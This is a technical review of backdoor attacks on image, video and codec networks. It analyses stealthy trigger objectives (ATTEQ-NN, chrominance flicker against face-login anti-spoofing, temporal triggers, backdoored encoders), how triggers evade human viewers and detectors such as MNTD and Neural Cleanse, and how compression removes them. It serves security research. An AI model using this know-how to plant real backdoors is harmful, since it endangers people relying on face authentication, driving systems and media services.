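$$\min_{\delta,\,F_A}\; L(x, F_V(x); F_A) \;+\; \lambda\, L(x_t, y_t; F_A) \;+\; \omega\, \|x_t - x\|_\infty$$

Here F_V is an honestly trained model, F_A is the backdoored model and δ is the trigger. x is the original image, x_t is the same image with the trigger, and y_t is the label the attacker wants.

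The first term penalises the backdoored model when its output for an ordinary picture differs from the honest model's, which protects clean performance. The second penalises it when a triggered picture does not receive the attacker's label. The third is the largest change to any single pixel, and penalising it keeps the trigger faint. The weights λ and ω set how much the second and third terms count.

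The third term is a crude measure of visibility. One altered pixel in a blue sky counts the same as a whole altered square, provided the largest change is equal. For the step that shapes the trigger, Gong and colleagues therefore add their "QoE" term, which is based on SSIM:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \left( L(x_t, F_A) + \lambda\, \|x_t - x\|_\infty + \eta\, \text{SSIM} \right)$$

In this formula λ weights the pixel change, and η, which they set to 0.1, weights similarity.

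As printed, the formula has the wrong sign. SSIM is higher when two pictures are more alike, so minimising the total would favour triggers that make the picture look less like the original. The extended 2024 version, *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, has the same plus sign in both places where the objective appears. The surrounding text in both papers describes a term that limits the loss of perceptual quality, so the researchers probably meant to subtract SSIM or to add 1 − SSIM. Only the code could show which sign the experiments used.

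Even with the right sign, the term has a small effect on the total. Raising SSIM from 0.95 to 0.99 changes it by 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.004. If L is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classifiers, raising the model's confidence in the attacker's label from 99% to 99.4% has about the same effect. The term can affect which trigger is selected when several work about equally well, but it would rarely outweigh a real difference in effectiveness.

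Neither paper tests the attack with and without the SSIM term, though both measure the effect of adding other components, such as better trigger placement. ATTEQ-NN's triggers may look natural mainly because they are small and partly transparent, so a good result in a viewing test would not show that the QoE term had helped.

There is much clearer evidence that the trigger's placement matters. Gong and colleagues use a second network to estimate which parts of a picture matter most when a classifier recognises the attacker's chosen label, which for a deer might be the antlers. They put the trigger in the most important pixels, which need not be adjacent. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, an opaque four-pixel trigger succeeded 58% of the time as a square in the corner and 96% of the time in the pixels chosen this way. With 16 pixels, the success rates were 96% and 98% respectively.

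Good placement therefore lets an attacker use a smaller trigger. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the trigger easier to notice, because people tend to look at the same parts of a picture that the classifier relies on. For example, a mark on a deer's antlers is easier to notice than one in the grass behind the animal.

### The cost of a fainter trigger

The strongest control over visibility in ATTEQ-NN is transparency, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the trigger completely covers the original pixels, and higher values let more of them show through. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.4 and the trigger's value there is 0.9, ordinary blending gives 0.70 at a transparency of 0.4 and 0.50 at 0.8.

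Gong and colleagues measured attack success at ten levels of transparency. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNette (photographs in ten classes). CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images are 32 by 32 pixels, and ImageNette images are 224 by 224.

| Transparency | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 SSIM | GTSRB success | ImageNette success | ImageNette SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
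| 0 | 97.6% | 0.9438 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.9944 |
| 0.4 | 97.3% | 0.9690 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 0.9958 |
| 0.7 | 79.0% | 0.9886 | 85.5% | 92.2% | 0.9979 |
| 0.8 | 18.5% | 0.9934 | 75.7% | 84.9% | 0.9986 |
| 0.9 | 14.5% | 0.9980 | 43.5% | 72.5% | 0.9995 |

Making the trigger more transparent barely lowers the attack's success rate up to a transparency of 0.4. Beyond that the rate falls, and on CIFAR-10 it drops sharply between 0.7 and 0.8, to 18.5%. With ten classes, about 10% of pictures would receive the attacker's label by chance, so the backdoor has nearly stopped working. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the drop is even sharper, from 84.6% at 0.8 to 1.2% at 0.9. A transparency that works on one set of pictures may therefore fail on another.

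SSIM barely reflects these changes. On CIFAR-10 it rises by only 0.005 as the attack goes from usually working to hardly ever working. SSIM is also a poor way to compare visibility across image sizes. An opaque trigger on ImageNette has an SSIM of 0.9944, higher than that of the partly transparent (0.4) trigger on CIFAR-10, yet Gong and colleagues describe opaque triggers as visible and easy to detect. The ImageNette trigger covers only 64 of 50,176 pixels, and SSIM is poor at measuring such small, strong changes.

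For the main experiments, Gong and colleagues chose a transparency of 0.4 for small pictures and 0.7 for large ones. At those settings, concealing the trigger lowered the attack's success rate by at most one percentage point on the small pictures. The rate fell by 6 points on ImageNette, and from 98.5% to 83% on a set of large flower photographs. Video frames are more like the larger pictures, so concealment may reduce success more in streaming than it did on CIFAR-10.

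An attacker can recover some of the lost success by making the trigger bigger or poisoning more data. On the flower photographs, a 20-by-20-pixel trigger succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 83% for an 8-by-8 trigger, but SSIM fell from 0.997 to 0.986. When Gong and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the flower data from 15% to 30%, success rose from 83% to 100%, though a high poisoning ratio makes the model easier to detect.

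Printing a trigger is harder than adding it to a file. Gong and colleagues printed 300 pictures, photographed them with a phone from 30 cm away under different lighting and at different angles, and found success rates above 37.78% in every condition. The trigger in this test was fully opaque (a transparency of 0), so the result is not evidence that a barely visible one would still work after being printed and photographed.

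Some attackers may want one model to respond to several triggers, each leading to a different label. In *SFIBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing attacks of this kind cannot guarantee triggers that are both distinct and stealthy when the attacker has no inside knowledge of the model. ATTEQ-NN's attacker has that knowledge. With seven triggers, its average success fell moderately, from 97% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and from 83% to 74% on the large flower photographs.

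With a weighted sum such as ATTEQ-NN's, the attacker must decide in advance how much visibility to accept for an extra point of success. Security Boulevard's *LADDER* (2026), the abstract of an NDSS 2025 conference paper, describes an alternative that maintains a population of triggers. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies the triggers and keeps the better ones, favouring those that no other trigger beats on every goal.

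The CIFAR-10 results for ATTEQ-NN illustrate the idea. A transparency of 0.1 gave 97.1% success and an SSIM of 0.949. A setting of 0.4 did better on both measures, so there is no reason to keep 0.1. Neither 0.4 nor 0.7 is better on both, because one succeeds more often and the other changes the picture less. LADDER then applies preferences to exclude impractical triggers, presumably including any that are perfectly invisible but never work.

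### The user study

Gong and colleagues recruited 50 students and faculty members aged 20 to 30 and explained the attacks to them before the tests, which should have made the triggers easier for them to spot than for an unsuspecting viewer. The study used 55 images and drew on four collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and a small version of the flower photographs.

ATTEQ-NN compares its attack with four others. BadNets, TrojanNN and RobNet have visible triggers. Hidden Backdoor (HB) disguises poisoned pictures to resemble ordinary examples of the attacker's target label.

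In the similarity test, volunteers saw a clean picture beside its triggered version and rated the likeness from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("look exactly the same"), giving 11,000 answers in total. More than half of the ATTEQ-NN pictures scored above 4.84, and HB's scores were slightly lower. The median score was below 3.5 for each attack with visible triggers.

In the inspection test, volunteers saw the same kind of pair in random order and had to pick the picture with the trigger. The median share of correct answers per picture was below 58% for ATTEQ-NN and above 90% for each visible trigger.

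In the detection test, volunteers viewed pairs of pictures and decided whether each pair contained a trigger. Each pair had either two clean pictures or one clean and one triggered picture.

| Attack | Correct answers in the detection test |
|---|---|
| ATTEQ-NN | 45% |
| HB | 56% |
| TrojanNN | 90% |
| RobNet | 93% |
| BadNets | 93% |

The difference between 45% and 90% or more is too large to be sampling chance, and it agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that visible patches are easy to spot. On tiny images, ATTEQ-NN's triggers are much harder to see than a white square.

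Whether the triggers are invisible is less certain. Gong and colleagues describe a rate of 58% in the inspection test as close to random guessing, but if 50 people were only guessing, the median over 55 or more pictures should fall within about three points of 50%. A median near 58% would mean that volunteers who could compare the two versions did slightly better than chance.

The detection rates combine missed triggers with false alarms. A volunteer who missed every trigger could receive the same score as one who suspected every pair, depending on how many pairs contained a trigger, which Gong and colleagues do not report. The comparison with HB is also difficult because HB's designers meant it to disguise pictures in the training data, so its 56% may not apply to the pictures that would later activate the backdoor.

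The size of the pictures is the most serious limit. They were 32 by 32 pixels, and a frame of high-definition video has 2,025 times as many pixels. Gong and colleagues also cite the user study in support of their settings for the larger photographs, but volunteers saw no pictures from those collections, so the claim that people can hardly see the trigger at 224 by 224 pixels rests on sample images and SSIM.

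The study's participants did not watch any videos. A mark that is hard to find in a photograph could become obvious in a video if it stayed still while the scene moved behind it, or if it flickered from frame to frame.

### Filters and colour shifts

Gong and several co-authors also developed KerbNet, which uses image filtering as the trigger rather than a particular set of pixels. *A4O* (2025), a later paper on backdoors, lists the KerbNet paper as published in 2023 in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, with a title that describes it as "a qoe-aware kernel-based backdoor attack framework".

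A kernel is a small grid of numbers that tells a filter how to combine each pixel with its neighbours. In an invented example, a three-by-three kernel gives the central pixel a weight of 0.6 and each of its eight neighbours a weight of 0.05. In a patch of clear sky where every pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the filter changes nothing, because the weighted average is still 0.8. At the edge of a dark roof, where three of the neighbours have a brightness of 0.2, the same pixel becomes

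$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times (5 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.2) = 0.71$$

The filter adapts to each picture, softening edges and leaving flat areas alone. The backdoor responds to how the picture as a whole has changed, so an inspector has no fixed mark to find.

A filtered picture can look natural without being close to the original, as with the Instagram filter in Liu and colleagues' study. Optimising for similarity to the original could therefore rule out a filter that most inspectors would accept.

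*Color Backdoor* (2023) applies the same colour shift to every pixel. It searches for an effective trigger within limits on how unnatural the result may look, set using PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, the learned measure of perceptual distance. ATTEQ-NN instead uses a weighted sum, in which a large enough gain in attack success can always outweigh an increase in the trigger's visibility.

The limits still depend on comparing the image with the original. A trigger that raised one of the three colour channels by 0.05 everywhere, on a scale of 0 to 1, would give a PSNR of about 31 dB. That is low for an attack described as stealthy, but a viewer without the original might think the photograph was taken in slightly warmer light.

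*Color Backdoor* argues that triggers made from small pixel changes or special image styles, including Instagram filters, sacrifice robustness, and that common image preprocessing easily defeats them. A uniform colour shift should survive preprocessing better because it affects the whole picture. For streaming, this robustness may matter more than a few points of SSIM, since a service resizes and compresses nearly everything it handles.

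### Vision transformers

The ATTEQ-NN experiments of 2022 used convolutional networks, which analyse a picture by combining information from small neighbouring regions. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* extends the attack to vision transformers. These divide a picture into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and calculate how much weight to give every patch when processing the others. The extended attack keeps the same general objective but changes how the search for a trigger uses the model's internal signals.

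The extension compares the new attack with four others designed for vision transformers. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where a lower LPIPS means a closer match to the original:

| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBIA | 98.4% | 0.9475 | 0.151 |
| DBAVT | 96.0% | 0.9905 | 0.046 |
| BAVT | 80.3% | 0.9995 | 0.084 |
| TrojViT | 98.7% | 0.9145 | 0.612 |
| Extended ATTEQ-NN | 98.9% | 0.9996 | 0.011 |

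The new attack does best on all three measures. Its advantage over BAVT, which adapts HB, depends on the measure, because their SSIM scores are practically equal while BAVT's LPIPS is nearly eight times as high. The researchers judged by eye that both looked natural, but described DBAVT's triggers as visible despite an SSIM of 0.99. DBAVT adapts WaNet, the warping attack that Liu and colleagues' participants usually missed. The researchers may have looked more critically than participants in a viewing test would, or the adapted version may be cruder than the original.

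The SSIM of 0.9996 is not comparable with the 0.969 that ATTEQ-NN achieved on CIFAR-10 in 2022. The transformer needs pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so the researchers enlarged the small ones. The new trigger covers 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the enlarged picture, whereas the old one covered 1.6% of the small picture. That difference alone would probably raise the SSIM.

The evidence that people would miss these triggers consists of scores and sample pictures, with no new user study. Some of the numbers need checking. DBAVT's LPIPS is listed as 0.9911 on the large flower photographs, while its other LPIPS scores are all below 0.05, which suggests a misprint. The new attack's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 98.77% in one table and 89.82% in another, with the same attack success rate in both.

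### Hidden from people, exposed in the model

A backdoored network has to respond to its trigger, however faint, so someone who can examine the network may find the backdoor without seeing a triggered image.

According to Gong and colleagues, HB's poisoned pictures resemble ordinary examples of the attacker's label in their pixels, but resemble triggered pictures in their features, the intermediate values that the network calculates on the way to a label. A person looking at the poisoned pictures therefore sees nothing odd, but a program that compares features might detect that some pictures with the same label do not belong together.

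Gong and colleagues' tests of defences give some direct evidence that a trigger that is hard to see does not necessarily make the backdoored model harder to detect. MNTD, a classifier trained on 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean models, detected the models produced by all four attacks compared with ATTEQ-NN. One of these was HB, whose pictures were nearly as hard for volunteers to spot as ATTEQ-NN's, but its model was no harder for MNTD to detect than one that responded to a white square.

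Volunteers easily saw RobNet's trigger, but it evaded both STRIP, which looks for inputs whose label is suspiciously stable, and Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse did flag HB, whose trigger is hidden, wherever its attack had worked.

ATTEQ-NN evaded the detector MNTD in some cases, according to the 2022 paper, and in all cases, according to the extension. When Gong and colleagues left out a part of the training that keeps the backdoored model similar to a clean one, MNTD detected the backdoor. The trigger design was the same with and without this part, which suggests that the training, rather than the trigger's appearance, made the difference. Gong and colleagues give no detection rates for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

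A faint trigger may still evade some defences more easily. Gong and colleagues suggest that a low-strength trigger is harder to reconstruct with Neural Cleanse, but they did not test this by running the defence at several levels of transparency.

A trigger can also leave traces that people would miss but software would detect. According to the LADDER abstract from Security Boulevard, designing a trigger in a single domain, such as pixel values alone, introduces both visual and spectral anomalies. A picture's spectrum describes how much of it consists of broad areas and how much of fine detail. A faint, regular pattern spread over a photograph may go unnoticed among leaves or hair but show up in the spectrum as an unusual amount of detail at one scale.

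## Hiding a trigger in moving and compressed video

Motion can expose a trigger that nobody would notice in a photograph. If faint noise stays in the same place while the camera pans, it can look like dirt on the lens. If the noise changes with every frame, it may look like ordinary camera grain, but a larger pattern that changes as often will flicker. Video also lets an attacker spread a trigger across many frames, so that each contains little of it.

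### Triggers that use time

The simplest video trigger is a still-image trigger repeated in every frame. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared this static trigger with a dynamic one, such as a patch that changes position in each frame. They attacked action recognition networks, which label the activity in a short clip, and assumed that the attacker supplies the trained model.

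On UCF-101, a dataset of clips showing 101 kinds of action, both versions of all five triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on clean clips stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the 94% achieved by a model without the backdoor. These figures don't measure how the triggers look during playback, and a patch that jumps around the screen is probably easier to notice than a stationary one.

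Video systems often analyse only a sample of the frames and crop the ones they use. Hammoud and colleagues point out that sampling can skip a trigger that appears in only one frame, and cropping can remove a trigger placed in a corner.

They also tried triggers that imitate common faults: a lag of two or three frames, motion blur, and the glitches that appear when compressed video is damaged. Across three datasets, lag succeeded 97.2% to 98.8% of the time, blur 97.5% to 99.9%, and compression glitches 98.5% to 99.9%. These triggers visibly spoil the picture, but a viewer would probably blame the camera or the connection. In streaming, the same faults also occur by accident, so a backdoor that responds to glitches could activate unintentionally, and a buyer who tested the network on badly received video might discover it.

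Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, spread the trigger over the whole clip. A Fourier transform can represent a clip as a sum of waves that vary across the picture and over time. The attack changes the strength of some of these waves and converts the result back into video:

$$v' = \sum_{n} \left(r_n + \delta\, \mathbb{1}[n \in I]\right) b_n$$

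Here b is a wave and r is its strength in the original clip. The attacker adds δ only to the strengths of the waves in the chosen set I. Each wave extends through the entire clip, so the change slightly alters nearly every pixel of every frame.

Li and colleagues compared this trigger with several still-image triggers repeated in every frame:

| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over time | 41.6 dB | 0.972 |
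| FTrojan (faint changes to each frame's frequencies) | 47.4 dB | 0.982 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 34.3 dB | 0.842 |
| BadNets (patch) | 36.3 dB | 0.173 |

They used localised versions of both measures, which probably explains why the small patch has such a low SSIM.

With 20% of the training clips poisoned, the trigger succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time across twelve combinations of four networks and three datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points in the best case, but by more than 7 points in two of the combinations. A buyer who knew how accurate a model without the backdoor could be might notice a loss of that size. The trigger also withstood one kind of frame sampling, still succeeding 96.4% of the time when the researchers put it in 32 frames and then discarded half of them.

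The claim that people cannot see this trigger is based on PSNR, SSIM and sample frames. None of these would reveal flicker, which matters because the trigger is designed to vary over time.

Adding up a recording's frames before comparing them can hide a trigger. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness, called events. The attack hides its trigger in the timing of these events. Adding up the events at each pixel over the whole recording gives identical results for the clean and triggered versions, with an SSIM of 1.00. Their average frame-by-frame SSIM is only 0.20 to 0.26, depending on how the attack shifts the events. The backdoor succeeded on every triggered test recording. According to the paper, the trigger is stealthy only when the timing has been discarded.

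### A flicker in the blue channel

Some face login systems first check that the camera is looking at a living person. Otherwise an impostor could log in by holding up a phone playing a video of an authorised user, which is called a rebroadcast attack. A detector labels each video as live or rebroadcast, and only those labelled live go on to a second network that identifies the face. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, hid a backdoor in the detector so that it would accept a rebroadcast video carrying the trigger.

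In this clean-label attack, the attacker alters some of the live training videos, and the trigger has to go undetected when a company inspects the videos before training.

The trigger is a rhythmic change in the amount of blue. In frame j, the attacker multiplies every blue value by

$$(1-\Delta) + \Delta \cos\left(\frac{2\pi (j-1)}{T}\right)$$

where Δ sets the strength and T is the number of frames in each cycle. The main experiments used T = 2, which makes the factor alternate between 1 and 1 − 2Δ. At Δ = 0.07, the first frame is unchanged, the second loses 14% of its blue, the third is unchanged, and so on. Red and green stay the same throughout.

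Two findings suggest that people will not see this trigger. The eye is less sensitive to blue light than to red or green, and Guo and colleagues found that a fast alternation was less visible than a slow one of the same strength.

In the usual brightness formula for high-definition video, blue contributes about 7% of the brightness of a grey pixel and green about 72%. Removing 14% of the blue therefore darkens the pixel by about 1%, while removing 14% of the green would darken it by about 10%.

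PSNR weights the three colours equally, so it would not reflect this advantage. If every colour value in a frame is 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, removing 14% of either the blue or the green gives a PSNR of about 28 dB for that frame.

Guo and colleagues judged the trigger hard to notice below Δ = 0.1 and imperceptible at 0.07. They supported this with sample frames and a video posted online, but did not run a viewing test. At 25 frames a second, the blue would dip 12.5 times a second. People vary in their sensitivity to flicker, and whether they notice it could also depend on the screen and on how much of the scene is blue.

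Clean-label poisoning is also difficult because a network can learn to recognise a live video from its ordinary features without relying on the trigger. When the researchers poisoned randomly chosen live videos, the attack mostly failed. It worked much better when they chose videos that were hard for a substitute detector to classify, because their ordinary features were less helpful. This selection requires access to most of the training data, including videos the attacker does not alter.

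The table shows attack success rates for a detector that combines an image network with a memory of earlier frames. The trigger in the training videos was always weak (Δ = 0.07), but the researchers varied its strength in the videos used to activate the backdoor. The percentages in the headings are shares of the 410 live training videos.

| Blue removed from every second frame | Random videos, 40% poisoned | Hard videos, 30% poisoned | Hard videos, 40% poisoned |
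|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.9% | 52.4% | 74.8% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 90.4% |
| 40% | 5.6% | 78.5% | 97.8% |
| 60% | 6.8% | 79.2% | 97.6% |

The success rates near 98% come from a much stronger flicker than the one the researchers called imperceptible. That may not matter at an unattended login, where nobody watches the activating video. A streaming audience would be watching, so the figures in the top row are fairer for streaming. The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. With only 10% of the live videos poisoned, the success rate never exceeded 6%, even at full strength.

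Clean accuracy fell from about 99% to 97.6% with 30% of the live videos poisoned and to 96.2% with 40%. At 40%, the detector made nearly four errors per 100 videos, up from about one.

The attack also has to leave the face recognisable, since the second network must still identify the authorised user. That network identified every triggered face correctly, even with 60% of the blue missing from alternate frames. The test was easy, because the training and test images came from the same videos of the same 50 people.

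The attack's success rate varied with the detector and the data. A different type of video network was easier to attack, with a 98.2% success rate when the trigger reduced blue by 20% in alternate frames and 30% of the live videos were poisoned. That network's accuracy on clean videos was 94.5%, compared with 99% for an unpoisoned version. With the same settings, the attack succeeded only 58.8% of the time against the original type of detector on another set of face videos.

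A colour change that covers the whole frame should survive cropping and resizing. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar trigger based on brightness survived being shown on a screen and re-recorded by a camera. Changing the frame rate could do more damage. If a service halved the frame rate by dropping every second frame, the remaining frames would all have the same amount of blue, and the flicker would be gone. Guo and colleagues did not test this, and they did not compress the triggered videos with a codec.

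### What compression removes

Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail that viewers would hardly miss, and many invisible triggers consist of such detail. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Suppose a trigger adds a fine pattern with a strength of 4 to an otherwise smooth block, and JPEG rounds that strength to the nearest multiple of 20. The stored value is 0, so the trigger disappears from that block.

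Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Inevitable Encounters*, tested how much this matters for backdoors in image classifiers. They compressed poisoned training sets, trained classifiers on the decompressed images, and measured how well the backdoors worked. According to the paper, the three triggers in the next table are highly effective without compression. These are their success rates after JPEG compression, for two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10:

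| Trigger | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| BppAttack (fewer distinct colour values) | 43.9% | 13.0% |
| WaNet | 73.3% | 17.4% |

FTrojan did little better than the 10% expected by chance on either classifier. WaNet warps the picture instead of adding fine detail, which helps explain its better result on ResNet18. But it did poorly on MobileNetV2, so whether a trigger survives depends on the classifier as well as the compression.

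Clean-label attacks, whose triggers are often especially faint, were also fragile. After compression with a learned codec, two of them succeeded only 10% and 17% of the time on a dataset of traffic signs.

The researchers also tested FTrojan at several levels of JPEG compression. They took a version that still worked after one compression and compressed the traffic-sign images again. JPEG quality settings go up to 100, and lower settings discard more detail.

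| Second compression | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 89.3% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 25.6% |
| JPEG quality 75 | 17.9% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 10.8% |

Most of the loss happened by quality 90, a light compression that people usually struggle to see. FTrojan also had the best PSNR and SSIM of all the triggers that Li and colleagues compared on video. Its changes are faint enough to score very well, but that faintness also makes them easy for a codec to discard. A high similarity score for an uncompressed file is therefore poor evidence that the trigger will survive compression.

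Li, Chen and Chen also found triggers that survive compression.

Their main experiments concern planting a backdoor through compressed training data. An attacker who supplies a finished model can avoid that problem by training it on uncompressed images, but the trigger must still survive in the video meant to activate the backdoor. In a more directly relevant experiment, the researchers filtered the fine detail out of triggered test images, and the success rate fell sharply.

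All these images were 64-by-64-pixel stills. A video codec predicts much of each frame from other frames and stores the difference, which could help or harm a trigger. A trigger that stays still might need few bits to carry from frame to frame. The alternating blue would give the codec a new difference to store each time, and at a low bitrate the codec might smooth it out. But a colour change across the whole frame has little fine detail, so it might survive the rounding that destroys FTrojan. Only a test with a real codec could show which effect is larger.

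The codecs in these experiments are honest and remove triggers by accident, whereas a codec can also contain a backdoor of its own.

### Segmentation, interactive video and driving

In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked video networks that do more than label clips. Quality means something different in each of the three attacks below, and none of them depends on an invisible trigger.

**Video segmentation.** A segmentation network follows an object through a video and outputs a mask that marks the object's pixels. In SAM2, a widely used model, the user selects the object with a prompt such as a click or a box. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, trained such networks to output an empty mask for the selected object when a trigger appears.

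Older image attacks succeeded only about 5% of the time, because the prompt kept the network's attention on the selected object. The new attack first trains the encoder, which analyses frames, to separate triggered frames from clean ones. It then trains the decoder, which draws the mask, to respond to the difference. On DAVIS, a standard video dataset, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time with click prompts and 5% of the data poisoned.

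The study measured clean performance, the nearest equivalent here to ordinary service quality. On clean DAVIS videos, the backdoored model had a mean intersection over union of 0.596, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure divides the area shared by the predicted and correct masks by the total area they cover. A second score, which also accounts for the accuracy of the outlines, was 0.411. Zhang and colleagues call these results competitive, but they can show that quality was preserved only if they are compared with the scores of a model without the backdoor. Neither score measures how a picture looks to a viewer, and the idea of preserving visual quality doesn't apply to an empty mask.

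An interactive video generator creates video in response to a user's actions, such as turning a virtual camera. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a short sequence of camera movements as the trigger. After the user makes those movements, the picture freezes and stops responding to commands. The trigger need not appear in any image, so input quality is hardly a relevant measure.

Wu and colleagues measured ordinary quality on videos generated without the trigger, using Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and CLIPSIM, which estimates how well a video matches its text description. The attack deliberately degrades triggered videos by freezing them, but each frame could still look sharp, so a quality check that scored frames one at a time might rate these videos highly.

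To detect freezing, the researchers calculated SSIM between neighbouring frames in a sample taken after the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the average difference, 1 − SSIM, was at most 0.27, the lowest value among 100 ordinary videos. This definition is generous, since identical frames would score 0. They also asked ten volunteers to judge whether each video had frozen, which is better evidence of what a user would experience.

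The average success rate was 91.0% when the trigger consisted only of camera movements, and 80.4% when the backdoor also required a particular word in the text prompt and a pattern in the starting image. The study used one generator and 100 test clips.

**Driving world models.** A video world model predicts what will happen next in a scene, and a self-driving system can use the prediction to plan its path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a model that takes four frames from a car's front camera and predicts the next four. The trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet coming towards the car. The backdoored model removes the rider from its prediction, so the planner keeps the car moving as if the road were clear.

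The researchers inserted the trigger, a rider, into existing footage and adjusted its size and position from frame to frame to make the movement look natural. An inspector would see the rider but have no reason to be suspicious.

Poisoning 5% of the training sequences made the rider disappear from the prediction in 92.5% of tests in which all four input frames contained the trigger. The planner chose an unsafe action in 90.3% of tests, although the researchers had not poisoned its training data. Both failures occurred in 86.2% of tests.

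Shuai and colleagues tested the backdoored model without its trigger. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and VBench, a set of tests for generated video. They also measured how far the planned path was from the real one. FID and the path error were comparable to those of a model trained without the backdoor.

For the attack to work, the triggered output must also look good, because the false prediction has to pass for a normal empty road. Training encourages this by using real footage of the road without the rider as the target. However, the main success rate is based only on whether the rider is missing, so a blurred, empty road would also count as a success.

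### No test found on a streaming path

A search of one archive of research papers for studies that re-encode video containing a trigger with H.264, a widely used codec, found none that followed the trigger through a streaming service. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

The existing experiments each cover a small part of that path. Li and colleagues discarded frames, Hammoud and colleagues used compression faults as triggers, and Li, Chen and Chen compressed still images. A proper test would follow a trigger through resizing, encoding, any frame-rate change and upscaling on the television. Researchers would need to measure how well the trigger worked at each bitrate and ask viewers whether they noticed anything in the video they received.

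A faint trigger might survive in a 15 Mbps stream on a fast home connection but vanish from a 1 Mbps stream of the same film on a phone. A single attack success rate measured on uncompressed files would not describe either case.

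## Backdoors in learned codecs and upscalers

Researchers have planted backdoors in learned codecs and upscalers. Some backdoored codecs produce much larger files for pictures that contain the trigger, without changing how the pictures look. Others produce pictures that look normal but cause errors in the software that analyses them.

### How a codec balances size and quality

*End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder network turns the picture into a compact set of numbers, which the codec rounds. A probability model estimates how likely each rounded number is, and the codec uses fewer bits for likelier numbers. A number with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, while one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. A decoder network then turns the numbers back into a picture.

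Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = R + \lambda D$$

R is the rate, the expected number of bits. D is the distortion, usually the MSE between the original picture and the reconstruction. The weight λ sets how much distortion counts, so a larger λ produces better pictures and bigger files.

Suppose a change to the encoder saves 0.05 bits per pixel (bpp) but raises the MSE by 5, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. With λ at 0.0067, the extra distortion adds 0.034 to the loss, which is less than the 0.05 saved, so training pushes the encoder towards the change. With λ at 0.025, the extra distortion adds 0.125, so training pushes the encoder away from it. Many learned codecs offer several quality settings, each trained with its own λ.

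A backdoored codec can minimise both parts for ordinary pictures, just as a clean codec does, but maximise one part while holding the other steady for pictures that contain the trigger.

### A backdoor in the encoder alone

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger*, planted backdoors in still-image codecs. Poisoning the training data would have been difficult because a codec learns to reproduce its input, so there is no separate label to falsify. They instead assumed that the attacker has a trained codec but not the private data used to train it. The attacker retrains the encoder on public photographs, leaves the decoder and probability model unchanged, and gives the altered encoder to the victim.

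Existing decoders can still read the files, so viewers' devices need no change, and an inspection of the decoder would find nothing wrong.

In Yu and colleagues' attack, a small network adapts the trigger, a faint pattern, to each picture. Its target strength is a PSNR of 46 dB, which means that pixel values typically change by a little over one step out of 255. Participants in Redgrave and Czajka's study almost always missed noise of at most one step, so this trigger may well be invisible, but Yu and colleagues did not test it with viewers.

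To attack the file size, they trained the encoder and the trigger together to minimise

$$R(x) + \lambda \max\big(D(x),\, D(T(x))\big) - \beta R(T(x))$$

where x is an ordinary picture and T(x) is the same picture with the trigger. The first term keeps ordinary files small. The last term has a minus sign, so training rewards large files when the trigger is present. The middle term counts the distortion of whichever picture is worse, so the encoder cannot gain by letting triggered pictures deteriorate.

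The attack on picture quality reverses these roles. Training counts the larger of the two file sizes and rewards a low PSNR for triggered pictures.

Yu and colleagues also trained one encoder to respond to four triggers, each with a different effect. They tested it on the Kodak set, a standard collection of 24 photographs, each 768 by 512 pixels. The file sizes in the table are calculated from the average bits per pixel (bpp).

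| Codec and input | PSNR | Bits per pixel | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered codec, ordinary image | 31.08 dB | 0.2749 | 13.5 kB |
| Altered codec, ordinary image | 30.85 dB | 0.2600 | 12.8 kB |
| Altered codec, bit-rate trigger | 31.09 dB | 9.053 | 445 kB |
| Altered codec, reconstruction trigger | 5.02 dB | 0.2240 | 11.0 kB |

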